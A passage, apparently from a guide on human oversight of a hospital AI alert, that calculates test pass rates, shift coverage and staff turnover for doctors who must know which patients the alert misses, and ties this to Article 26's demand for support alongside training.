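The right pass mark depends on how much harm a mistake could do and what other safeguards exist, so no formula can set it. But the chance that a doctor passes at a given mark can be calculated. If the hospital requires at least nine correct answers out of ten on each failure, a doctor who would be right about 95% of all such cases passes 91% of the time. One who would be right about only 70% passes 15% of the time, and someone who guesses passes about 1% of the time.

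This seems a reasonable filter for one failure, but a doctor who is as good as the first on all three would pass all three sets only 76% of the time. Most of those who fail would pass if everyone were allowed a second attempt on new cases, but this would also raise the weaker doctor's chance of passing a given set from 15% to 28%. For the missed patients, where a doctor's ignorance could be fatal, the hospital might prefer to give a borderline candidate more cases and count them with her first ten, which would measure her knowledge more accurately than a second set of ten judged alone.

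A ward's average score is a poor guide to whether its patients are safe. If 19 doctors get all ten missed-patient cases right and one gets none, the average is 95%. It would be nearly the same if every doctor made one mistake in 20. But if the uninformed doctor covers the ward alone on five nights a month, no doctor on those nights knows that the absence of an alert means little for a chemotherapy patient. The hospital should therefore use the rota to calculate the share of shifts on which at least one person present has passed the test. If 80% of staff have passed and shifts are filled at random, that share is 80% with one person on duty and 96% with two (1 − 0.2²). Even the 96% figure overstates how well patients are protected if the informed person never sees them.

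These results also go out of date. In a department of 100 people where two leave at random each month and are replaced by untested newcomers, about 22 will be untested after a year. Some of the others will have forgotten what they knew, as Norman's calculator users did. Testing people when they arrive helps with permanent staff, but a temporary doctor who comes for one night will not work through 45 cases. It is more practical to tell her in one sentence at handover which patients the alert misses, then ask one question to check that she has understood.

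A doctor could pass every test of how well she understands the alert and still lack the time to oversee it. Suppose she covers wards with 12 immunosuppressed patients and, because she can't rely on the alert, needs ten minutes to examine each of them every four hours. That takes two of every four hours, before she has seen anyone else. Article 26 requires hospitals to give overseers the necessary support as well as training. For this doctor, that would mean a colleague to share the work, or a nurse who measures these patients' vital signs more often and calls her when they change.
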